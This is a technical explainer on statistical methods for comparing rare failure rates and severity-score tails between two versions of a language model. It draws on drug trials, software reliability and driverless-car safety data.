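Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. If both versions truly fail 3 times per 100,000, the one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in only about 1.5% of comparisons of this size. It can't give one when the two versions have four or fewer failures in total, and for larger totals the possible p-values usually skip from well below 5% to above it. The test therefore misses more real differences than it would if its false-alarm rate were actually 5%.

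Unconditional exact tests are designed to recover some of that lost power by not treating the total number of failures as fixed. The evaluator ranks all possible pairs of counts by how strongly each suggests that the new version is worse. For each failure rate the two versions could share, the evaluator then calculates the probability of a pair ranked at least as high as the observed one. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value, so the error guarantee holds whatever the shared rate is. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2021) reports that the best of these tests are generally more powerful than Fisher's.

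The mid-p adjustment is simpler. It counts half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. For 3 failures against 10, this is (143 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8192, or 0.029. The adjusted test can exceed its stated error rate, but rarely by much. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and failure rate, in which the mid-p test at the 5% level typically had an error rate of 5% or less in 90% to 95% of cases.

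The choice of method matters in the running example:

| Method | One-sided p-value for 3 against 10 | Error rate guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.046 | Yes |
| Mid-p version of Fisher's test | 0.029 | No |
| Unconditional test, ranking by mid-p value | 0.029 | Yes |
| Unconditional test, ranking by difference in rates | 0.49 | Yes |

The last row shows how poorly an unconditional test can perform when failures are rare. The test must be valid for every failure rate the two groups could share, including 50%. At that rate, two samples of 100,000 would routinely differ by hundreds of failures, so a difference of 7 would be unremarkable. Ranking by mid-p value avoids this problem because it compares each difference with the total number of failures. Another remedy, due to Berger and Boos, considers only shared rates that are plausible given the data, and adds a small penalty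 to the p-value to account for the chance that the true rate is not among them.

When exposures are equal and failures are rare, a Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives the same number as the mid-p value. Here, the Bayesian analysis gives a probability of 0.029 that the new version is no worse. The two numbers differ when exposures are unequal, as the example of two versions without failures showed.

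None of these p-values measures how many extra failures to expect. Fisher's test leads directly to an interval for the ratio, but the difference in rates alone does not determine its probabilities, so its interval for the difference is unnecessarily wide. Melded intervals, by Fay, Proschan and Brittain, instead combine the two groups' Clopper–Pearson limits.

For each group, the Clopper–Pearson limits at all confidence levels form two distributions of plausible failure rates, one from the lower limits and one from the upper limits. To find the lower limit for the difference, the evaluator draws repeatedly from the new version's lower distribution and the old version's upper distribution, subtracts the old rate from the new, and takes the 2.5% quantile. The upper limit uses the opposite pair and the 97.5% quantile. For 3 against 10 failures, the resulting melded interval runs from 1 fewer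 to 16 more failures per 100,000. At a million conversations a day, that is 10 fewer to about 160 more failures. For the ratio, the melded interval is 0.86 to 19, as before. Extensive calculations suggest that melded intervals reach their stated coverage, but Fay and Hunsberger note that nobody has rigorously proved it.

### Why statisticians have not agreed on a method

Comparing the means of two normal distributions with equal variances has an accepted solution, the t-test. Its p-value and confidence interval always agree, and more data give more power. Fay and Hunsberger show that no method for comparing two failure counts has all the properties that people expect from this case. Their examples include the following failures:

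- The p-value and the interval can disagree. For 7 events in 262 against 30 in 494, the common two-sided version of Fisher's test rejects an odds ratio of exactly 1 but accepts both 0.99 and 1.01. (The odds ratio is nearly the same as the rate ratio when events are rare.)
- More data can weaken the evidence whatever they show. For 5 successes in 9 against 7 in 7, one unconditional test gives a p-value of 0.0496. One more observation in the second group raises it to 0.051 if it is a success and 0.172 if it is a failure.
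- A test can be optimal but unusable. The most powerful unbiased test sometimes decides by a random draw, and in one example two researchers with the same data would have a 42% chance of reaching different verdicts.

Some standard software calculates the p-value with one method and the confidence interval with another, which makes the first problem worse. An evaluator can then report a significant difference next to an interval that contains the value for no difference.

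Fay and Hunsberger recommend intervals that allow the same chance of error on each side, because people nearly always want to know which group is worse. They suggest one-sided Fisher tests with melded intervals for speed, and the unconditional test that ranks by mid-p value for more power on a ratio. If a guaranteed error rate is not essential, they consider the mid-p version of Fisher's test a good approximation. For a difference in rates, they recommend an unconditional test that ranks by the observed difference and breaks ties. Breaking ties barely changes the 0.49 in the running example, so their advice on differences does not apply to very rare failures in large samples.

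Statisticians have long disputed whether a test should condition on the total number of failures, which means treating it as fixed. The evaluator did not fix the total at 13, and repeating the evaluation would probably produce a different one. Critics of conditioning argue that an error rate should describe what happens across all such repeats, and by that measure Fisher's test has less power than it could. The statistician Frank Yates replied that the total gives almost no information about which version is worse. He also thought that the loss of power mattered mainly to people who fix a significance level and report only accept or reject, when they could report the p-value itself. Most discussants of his paper agreed, including George Barnard, who had first proposed the unconditional approach. Herman Chernoff later calculated that the total carries some information about the difference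 between the two rates, but very little unless they are far apart.

When failures are rare, theory also supports conditioning on the total. Cunen and Hjort apply a theorem showing that this gives the best inference about the ratio when the counts are Poisson. But their own version includes the same half-weight as the mid-p adjustment, so it doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within the stated limit. An evaluator who needs that guarantee has reason to use Fisher's test or a well-ranked unconditional test, though mid-p is a reasonable choice for the most accurate summary of a single comparison.

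### When a count is zero

If the old version has no failures and the new version has some, the observed ratio is infinite, but the exact interval still has a useful lower limit. For 0 failures against 5, the lower limit is 0.92, and for 0 against 6 it is 1.18. If neither version has failed, the interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity.

The common correction is to add 0.5 to each count. If the exposures are equal, this turns counts of 0 and 1 into a ratio of 3, and counts of 0 and 5 into a ratio of 11. When exposures differ, the correction can reverse the direction of a result. If the old version failed once in 100,000 conversations and the new version never failed in 10,000, the corrected rates are 1.5 and 5 per 100,000, so the new version appears to fail more than three times as often even though it had no failures.

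An interval shows the uncertainty better than a corrected ratio does. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis* (2025) compared two drugs for a skin disease. Its Bayesian interval for one side effect ran from 0.01 to 102.4, so the data were compatible with anything from a hundredfold decrease to a hundredfold increase.

Even when neither group has had a failure, the counts limit how much the failure rates plausibly differ. If each version has handled 100,000 conversations without a failure, the melded interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 3.7 per 100,000. Someone deciding whether to release the new version may find that reassuring, even though the ratio of the rates remains completely unknown.

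### The rosiglitazone debate

Zero counts become a larger problem when researchers combine many small studies. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and reported that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%. The finding led to warnings from regulators and years of argument. Only about 0.7% of patients in the trials had heart attacks, and even fewer died from cardiovascular causes.

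Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*, reanalysed a set of 48 trials, which added six that Nissen and Wolski had left out because they had no events. In 10 of the 48 trials nobody had a heart attack, and in 25 nobody died of cardiovascular causes. These are the odds ratios from a standard method, Mantel–Haenszel, with and without a correction of 0.5:

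| Outcome | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.42 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.23 (0.92 to 1.65) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.70 (0.98 to 2.93) | 1.13 (0.76 to 1.69) |

The continuity correction adds half an event to each group in a trial with no events. If the groups are equal in size, this pulls the combined ratio toward 1. If the drug group has 400 patients and the comparison group 200, the added half events make the drug appear to halve the risk. Many of the rosiglitazone trials had groups of unequal size, according to *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009). When the correction was applied to these trials, the result for heart attacks was no longer significant and most of the apparent increase in deaths disappeared.

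Friedrich and colleagues found that other defensible choices also changed whether the results were significant. When they kept only comparisons in which the groups differed by rosiglitazone alone, the increases in heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were both significant. When they analysed the difference in risk, which let them include trials without any events, neither was significant, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.16. Nearly all their estimates still suggested harm, so the analyses differed mostly in whether the results were significant at the 5% level.

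Researchers also disagree about dropping trials in which neither group had an event. The conditional method excludes them automatically because there are no failures to divide between the groups. But *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* (2024) cites simulations in which such trials contained information and could influence the conclusion. Their value depends largely on the quantity being estimated, since a trial without events provides no information by itself about the ratio but does limit the difference in risk. The disagreement does not extend to trials with events in only one group, which the conditional method uses without any correction. Such trials are common. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (2026) describes a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials in which 21 had major cardiovascular events in only one group and another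 15 had none.

If the ratio is the same in every study, a small extension of the coin-toss test can combine the studies. The analyst treats each study's total number of events as fixed, calculates the drug group's expected share from that study's exposures, and adds up the drug group's events across studies. Cunen and Hjort do this for six trials of lidocaine in heart attack patients, with 21 deaths in the control groups and 37 in the treated groups. No single trial is conclusive, but the combined interval for the ratio runs from 1.01 to 3.01. An evaluator could use the same calculation to combine tests of two model versions in several languages, even if the underlying failure rate differs between languages.

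The rosiglitazone trials had different patients, doses and lengths, so the ratio probably varied between them. XRRmeta, the method of Gronsbell and colleagues, allows for this variation. Within each trial, it again treats the drug group's share of the events as binomial. It assumes that the true shares, adjusted for group size, follow a beta distribution with a single peak across trials. For each possible average share, it simulates data under different amounts of variation between trials and keeps the largest p-value. The averages that this test does not reject form the confidence interval.

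An average share of 0.5 means no effect. XRRmeta gave 0.67 for heart attacks, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.82, and 0.79 for cardiovascular deaths, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.90. Both intervals exclude 0.5, the first only narrowly. In simulations with event rates around 1%, XRRmeta was the only one of six methods that always kept its false-alarm rate within 5%. When the true effect varied greatly between trials, the other five exceeded 5%, and most got worse as the number of trials grew.

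XRRmeta is exact only if its beta distribution describes the variation between trials, so unlike a comparison of two counts, it is not distribution-free. Its estimate also gives every trial with at least one event the same weight, so a trial with one heart attack counts as much as a trial with dozens. This equal weighting partly explains why its results suggest a stronger effect than the older methods do. The results describe the effect in the average trial, but a patient or regulator may care more about the effect on the average patient.

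## How many trials are needed, and how can a new version be shown to be no worse?

The comparison of 3 failures against 10 only narrowed the rate ratio to between 0.86 and 19, because thirteen failures are too few for a more precise estimate. An evaluator can calculate before a test how many failures are needed, which depends mostly on the size of the difference the test has to detect.

### The cost of detecting a doubled rate

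Suppose the new version fails twice as often as the old one, and the evaluator runs both on the same number of conversations. Each failure then comes from the new version with probability 2/3, so in the coin-toss test the evaluator has to tell a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual two-sided 5% level.

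In N tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N for the fair coin and 0.471/√N for the biased one. The result is significant if the share exceeds 1/2 by at least 1.96 × 0.5/√N. For this to happen 80% of the time, the biased coin's expected share has to lie above that threshold by a further 0.842 × 0.471/√N. The two expected shares differ by 1/6, so

1/6 = (0.980 + 0.397) / √N,

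which gives N ≈ 68. A third of these failures come from the old version, so the test needs about 23 expected failures in the old version and 46 in the new. If the old version fails once in 100,000 conversations, that means about 2.3 million conversations with each version. The calculation uses a normal approximation, and the exact test, which is slightly conservative, needs roughly 25 and 50 failures.

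The same calculation for other ratios gives these requirements:

| True ratio | Expected failures, old and new | Trials per version, old rate 1 in 10,000 | Old rate 1 in 100,000 | Old rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 431 and 517 | 4.3 million | 43 million | 430 million |
| 1.5 | 78 and 116 | 780,000 | 7.8 million | 78 million |
| 2 | 23 and 46 | 230,000 | 2.3 million | 23 million |
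| 3 | 7 and 22 | 72,000 | 720,000 | 7.2 million |

Within each row, the expected number of failures stays the same while the number of trials grows a hundredfold. Two million trials produce about 200 failures if the failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, which is plenty, but only about two if it occurs once in a million uses.

Extra data on one version helps only up to a point. If long use has already established the old version's rate almost exactly, detecting a doubling from one in 100,000 takes a little over 1 million conversations with the new version instead of 2.3 million.

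### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

If the old version fails in 3 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 6, a test of 100,000 conversations per version has only about a 9% chance of detecting the increase. The rest of the time, the evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the new version fails twice as often. A smaller test makes that report even more likely, so a company that treats "no significant difference" as permission to release rewards its developers for testing less.

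Even identical failure counts are weak evidence of equal failure rates when the counts are small. With 3 failures in each version, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.13 to 7.5.

### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because the evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the new version is unacceptably worse and tries to reject it. Before testing, the evaluator sets the non-inferiority margin, which defines how much worse is unacceptable. If the margin is a ratio Δ, the hypothesis is that the new failure rate is at least Δ times the old one. If it is a difference δ, the hypothesis is that the new rate exceeds the old one by at least δ.

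Suppose each version fails 20 times in 2 million conversations, and the margin is a ratio of 2. If the new version failed twice as often as the old one, it would be expected to produce about 27 of the 40 failures. The chance of it producing 20 or fewer would be 0.021, so the evaluator can reject a doubling at the one-sided 5% level. The 95% interval for the ratio, 0.51 to 1.96, also excludes a doubling. If each version had failed only 3 times, the chance of the new version producing 3 or fewer of the 6 failures would be 0.32, and the evaluator could not rule out a doubling.

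If the margin is instead a difference of 1 failure per 100,000, the new version still passes. With the same 20 failures for each version, the melded interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 per 100,000. At a million conversations a day, that rules out more than about 7 extra failures a day, and the margin allows 10.

Stricter margins require many more trials. If the two versions are equally reliable, an 80% chance of passing at the one-sided 5% level requires about 26 expected failures per version for a ratio margin of 2, 75 for a margin of 1.5, and 372 for a margin of 1.2. Far fewer are needed if the new version is better. For example, if it fails half as often as the old one, a margin of 1.5 requires about 14 expected failures in the old version and 7 in the new.

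A loose margin can let the failure rate climb over a series of releases. If each version may fail up to 1.2 times as often as the one before, the fifth update could fail about 2.5 times as often as the original without breaking the rule. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal this drift.

### When the old version was barely tested

More testing of the new version cannot make up for a small failure count in the old one. *Monitoring Rare Serious Adverse Events from a New Treatment*, by Fay, Huang and Twum-Danso, gives a severe example. A mass treatment programme against lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, planned to add a second drug, albendazole, to ivermectin. In areas where people also carry another worm, *Loa loa*, ivermectin occasionally causes serious neurological reactions. The researchers wanted to show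 that the combination did not cause more of them, but their only baseline was an earlier study of ivermectin alone, with 2 such reactions in 17,877 people, or 1.12 per 10,000.

Even if the programme treated so many people that the combination's rate became known exactly, and it was the same 1.12 per 10,000, the rate for ivermectin alone would still be uncertain. The one-sided 95% lower limit for a count of 2 is 0.36 expected events, or about 0.2 per 10,000, so the combination's rate could plausibly be 5.6 times that of ivermectin alone. For any ratio margin below 5.6, the probability of demonstrating non-inferiority therefore falls to zero as the number of people treated grows. By the same reasoning, the smallest difference margin the study could establish is 1.12 − 0.20 = 0.92 per 10,000.

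With fewer people, the power for these margins can be above zero, because the combination may by chance cause no reactions and look safer than it is. This becomes less likely as the sample grows.

Fay and colleagues found much more power with a difference margin of 1 per 10,000 than with a ratio margin of 2, although the two margins are nearly the same if the old rate is 1 per 10,000. Both tests have to allow for the possibility that the old rate is tiny, which can make the ratio enormous but barely changes the difference. Fay and colleagues generally prefer the difference, partly because a tiny old rate is the case that matters least for public health. But their proposed design uses a difference margin of 5 per 10,000, so if the old rate really is 1.12 per 10,000, a combination that causes five times as many reactions would still fall within the margin.

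The same limit applies to a language model whose predecessor had little testing. This table gives the smallest ratio margin that an evaluator can establish by testing only the new version, however long, if it fails at the rate observed for the old one:

| Failures recorded for the old version | Smallest ratio margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
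| 100 | 1.2 |

In the running example the old version failed 3 times, so even testing an equally reliable successor on a billion conversations could not rule out a tripled failure rate. If the old version never failed in its test, the evaluator cannot meet any ratio margin. A difference margin still works, but the old record then contributes nothing, and the evaluator has to show that the new version's rate is below δ.

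The drug researchers could not treat more people with ivermectin alone under the earlier study's conditions, but a developer who has kept the old model can run it on more conversations. When the old model's failure count is very low, this will often be a better use of the testing budget than more runs of the new model.

### What reliability engineers found

Engineers met these limits long before language models, in systems where a single failure can kill. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could contribute to confidence in such a figure. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no useful prior belief about it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving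 a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So even a 50:50 chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

An observer who is already confident in a program needs less testing, but only because most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief. In one example, the observer wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours. One prior belief that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting that long, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

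Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a long series of small improvements could build up the missing confidence, and their doubts apply directly to new model versions. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to the harm that fault could do. They thought only a long run without a failure could give confidence that a repaired program was no worse than before. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. During tests of one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

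Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini's original paper for a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, they think the main doubt is about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output is correct, rather than the number of trials. With language models, that method is the grader, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber real failures.

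### Driverless cars and human drivers

In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

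Showing that driverless cars are better takes far longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet five centuries. The test needs 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Over each of these distances, the driverless cars would be expected to have about 99 events, which again shows that the number of failures determines the power. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, and the distances would be longer if it had to be estimated.

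Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had almost covered the first of these distances, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes against 58 expected. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Three crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because the ratio is so extreme. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes against 1,020 expected.

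The human figures come from billions of miles, so their sampling error hardly matters. In a calculation with 34 Waymo crashes, Waymo found that the interval barely changed once the human benchmark exceeded 100 million miles. Whether the benchmark measures the right thing matters much more. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so using the wrong city's benchmark could change the ratio about fourfold.

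Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious crashes. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can be used to test whether the taxis are safer than current traffic, but not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The size of the difference also depends on the type of crash. Over an earlier 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with an injury but only 55% lower for all police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

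Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. It also pools all its software releases, because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. At its current crash rates, detecting a doubling in the rate of injury crashes from one release to the next would take about 34 million miles on each release. For serious-injury crashes, it would take about 2 billion miles on each. The published record is therefore strong evidence about the fleet's average performance since it began, but much weaker evidence about whether the latest release is as safe as the last.

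### Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

A common objection to these figures is that engineers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to use such evidence without inventing a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate any real vehicle could achieve. The method then uses the prior that is least favourable to the vehicle among those consistent with these statements.

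After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is no higher than a required bound p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

This is the worst case in which a good vehicle only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the requirement. Take the human death rate as p and a goal 100 times stricter as ε. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death bring the probability to 95%, instead of the 275 million of the classical calculation. With 50% prior confidence, the figure is 273 million, so the prior saves almost nothing. (The two kinds of 95% have different meanings, since one is a probability about the rate and the other describes how often a method errs.)

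A single death can also eliminate the saving. With the same 90% confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, an example value from Zhao and colleagues, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million for the classical method. In the least favourable prior, good vehicles almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this vehicle is not a good one.

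The argument then depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, after similar checks, proved free of safety faults in long use. They expect this evidence to be strongest for simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these more easily than a machine-learning model. But confidence grows slowly with past successes. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the probability that the next project will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2), for an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and confirming each one would take a very long period of use.

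The old version's record can serve as prior evidence about a new version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative Bayesian method for this case, and Zhao and colleagues extend their own method to a vehicle after a major update. To use the old record, the assessor must state a belief about how the two failure rates are related. If that belief is mainly that the update made nothing worse, the assessor has assumed most of what the comparison was supposed to show.

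## What can be said about severity scores without assuming their distribution?

Severity scores contain information that failure counts leave out. An evaluator can use this information without assuming a distribution, but only within the range of scores that the sample covers. Conclusions about scores above that range depend on a known maximum score or an assumption about the tail's shape.

### A band around the whole distribution

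The empirical distribution gives each of the n observed scores a probability of 1/n, so its tail probability at a threshold is the share of observed scores above it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far this share can be from the true tail probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all thresholds is at most

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the inequality with an unspecified constant in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. It holds for every distribution and covers all thresholds at once, so the evaluator can choose the threshold after looking at the scores.

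For 100,000 scores and 95% confidence, Δ is √(3.69 / 200,000), or about 0.0043. That is precise enough for the middle of the distribution but too imprecise for rare failures. If one score in 100,000 exceeds a threshold, the band for the true tail probability runs from 0 to 430 per 100,000. Reducing Δ to 1 in 100,000 would take about 18 billion scores. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for that one exceedance runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

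The DKW band is too wide in the tail because it has the same width at every threshold. With 100,000 scores, the standard error of the observed share is 158 per 100,000 when the true share is one half, but only 1 per 100,000 when the true share is 1 in 100,000. The band's width has to allow for the larger error.

Newer bands become narrower in the tail. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the tail probability, down to tail probabilities of roughly (ln ln n)/n. They leave the constants in their result unspecified, so an evaluator can't calculate a limit from it. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, supplies explicit constants. If none of 100,000 scores exceeds a threshold, the one-sided 95% upper limits on its tail probability are:

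| Method | Upper limit per 100,000 | Choice of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | 387 | Any, even after seeing the scores |
| Reeve's band, with its free constant near its best value | 14 | Any, even after seeing the scores |
| Exact binomial limit | 3.0 | One, fixed in advance |

An evaluator who cares about ten thresholds can fix all ten in advance and allow each a 0.5% chance of error. The exact limit then rises only to 5.3 per 100,000, so a band that covers every threshold is rarely worth the higher limit it gives.

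### Limits for high quantiles

The largest observed scores also give limits for quantiles. Each score has a probability of at most q of falling below the q-quantile, so the chance that all n scores fall below it is at most q^n. The sample maximum is therefore an upper limit for that quantile with confidence of at least 1 − q^n. These are the sample sizes that make it a 95% upper limit:

| Quantile | Scores needed |
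|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

By the rule of three, the largest of n independent scores has about a 95% chance of exceeding the q quantile when n is about 3/(1 − q). For the 99.999% quantile, n is about 300,000. With only 100,000 scores, the chance is about 63%.

Scores below the maximum can also serve as confidence limits for the 99.99% quantile. For a continuous score, the number of results above this quantile in 100,000 conversations approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10. The chance of four or fewer is 2.9%, so the fifth-largest score is an upper limit with 97.1% confidence. The chance of 18 or more is 1.4%, so the eighteenth-largest score is a lower limit with 98.6% confidence.

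To show that the new version has a higher 99.99% quantile than the old one, an evaluator needs a lower limit for the new version that is above an upper limit for the old. With 100,000 conversations each, this means the new version's eighteenth-largest score must be above the old version's fifth-largest. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then at most 2.9% + 1.4% = 4.3%. The same comparison is impossible for the 99.999% quantile, because even the largest score from 100,000 conversations with the old version is not a 95% upper limit.

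This way of combining limits is valid, but it requires a larger difference between versions than the coin-toss test does. At a threshold between the two scores in the example, the new version would have at least 18 exceedances and the old one at most 4. With a threshold fixed in advance, the coin-toss test would find 12 against 4 significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.038. Quantile limits are more useful for learning how severe the worst outputs are than for finding out only which version has more of them.

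Coarse scores can also keep the upper limit on a quantile too high, however large the sample. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score that equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its 50% quantile is 1, but a valid upper limit will usually stay at 2, because a tiny change in the probabilities would move the quantile to 2. Similarly, if a judge model grades harm in steps of 0.25, the limit can stay 0.25 too high.

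### What an unseen tail can hide

Suppose a developer alters a model so that each use has an extra 1/n probability of producing a far more severe output. The altered model has a probability of (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, of never producing that output in n uses. If it never does, its scores follow the same distribution as the original model's, so no analysis of them can reveal the change.

This limit applies to every distribution-free test. Suppose version A never exceeds some extreme severity, version B exceeds it once in 10 million uses, and the evaluator tests each version 100,000 times. If A instead had a one-in-a-million chance per use of exceeding that severity, it would be worse than B, but it would still have a 90.5% chance of producing no such output during the test.

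If a test correctly ranks the original A as safer with probability w, it must wrongly rank the altered A as safer with probability at least 0.905w. So if the probability of a wrong ranking is limited to 5%, w can be at most about 5.5%. Declaring A safer at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would do almost as well.

The problem is even worse for a mean. In 1956, Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that if scores may follow any distribution with a finite mean, no valid test of the mean can detect a real difference more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, however large the sample. Likewise, a valid 95% confidence interval for the mean must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

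A tiny probability of an enormous score can shift the mean by any amount. For example, a one-in-10-million chance of scoring a billion adds 100 to the mean, but a sample of 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of containing no such score.

If scores cannot be negative, we can still calculate a lower limit for the mean. Budde and colleagues estimate properties of mathematical models by simulating them at random. In one example, 1,000 runs averaged 12.90, and the confidence interval for the mean ran from 11.82 to infinity. The interval for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes was finite, from 7.28 to 9.21, because outcomes could not fall below zero.

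### Tail averages need a maximum score

For severity scores the worst outcomes are the highest ones, so an upper limit on the tail average requires a known maximum, M. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, derive a limit from the one-sided DKW inequality, whose error is ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). They assume that the worst fraction ε of outcomes all reach the maximum, and fill the rest of the tail with observed scores. For the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is at least ε, this gives

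upper limit = [(α − ε) · T + ε · M] / α,

where T is the observed average of the worst α − ε.

Suppose 100,000 outputs had the same proportions of each score as the hypothetical sample from the start, in which the worst 1% of outputs averaged 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.39% and the upper limit is 79. For the worst 0.1% of outputs, ε is larger than α, so this method can't give a limit below 100.

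Most of that gap comes from the DKW band. A tighter limit is possible because, for any threshold t, the tail average is at most t plus 1/α times the mean excess over t, where scores below t have an excess of zero. If the evaluator fixes t in advance, only the mean excess has to be estimated. Because the excess is bounded, the empirical Bernstein inequality can put an upper limit on its mean using the observed variance. With t = 10, this lowers the limit in the example from 79 to 55.

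The Bernstein limit still needs a maximum score, but it depends less on that maximum than the DKW limit does. If the maximum were raised to 200 and the observed scores stayed the same, the DKW limit would rise by 39 points and the Bernstein limit by less than 1.

Karimi and colleagues use their limit to compare an old program with a replacement written by a language model. They run both on the same tasks and calculate the tail average of the cost differences, new minus old. The new program's tail average can exceed the old one's by at most the tail average of these differences. If that value is negative, the new program's tail average and mean cost are both lower than the old one's.

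On the problem of placing servers near their users, all five replacement programs had a negative observed tail average, but only three had a negative upper limit at 99% confidence. Those three compare their own solution with the old program's and keep the better one, so they can't do worse and M is zero. For the other two, the researchers could only take M from the cost of the worst possible placement, and the highest upper limit was 372% of the old program's average cost.

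This test of paired differences can't show that rare failures have become rarer. If more than 5% of conversations score zero under both versions, their differences are zero, so the average of the worst 5% of differences can't be negative, even if the new version has eliminated every failure. The test can still put an upper limit on how much worse the new version's tail average might be.

### Comparing whole distributions

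Stochastic dominance avoids having to choose one threshold or one tail fraction. Version A has first-order dominance over version B if its tail probability is no higher at any threshold:

P(A > t) ≤ P(B > t) for every t.

First-order dominance requires every quantile of A's severity scores to be no higher than the same quantile of B's. Anyone who prefers lower severity should then prefer A. Second-order dominance requires the average severity of A's worst outcomes to be no higher than B's, whatever fraction of outcomes is included. At 100%, this average is the mean. Anyone who prefers lower severity and is averse to risk should then prefer A.

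First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. If A always scores 10 and B scores 0 or 20 with equal probability, A dominates only at second order. In the earlier example of a better mean with a worse tail, group A scores 0 or 20, and one in 1,000 of group B's outputs scores 95. Neither group dominates at either order, because group A has the higher tail average for the worst 1% of outputs (20 against 14), while group B has the higher tail average for the worst 0.1% (95 against 20).

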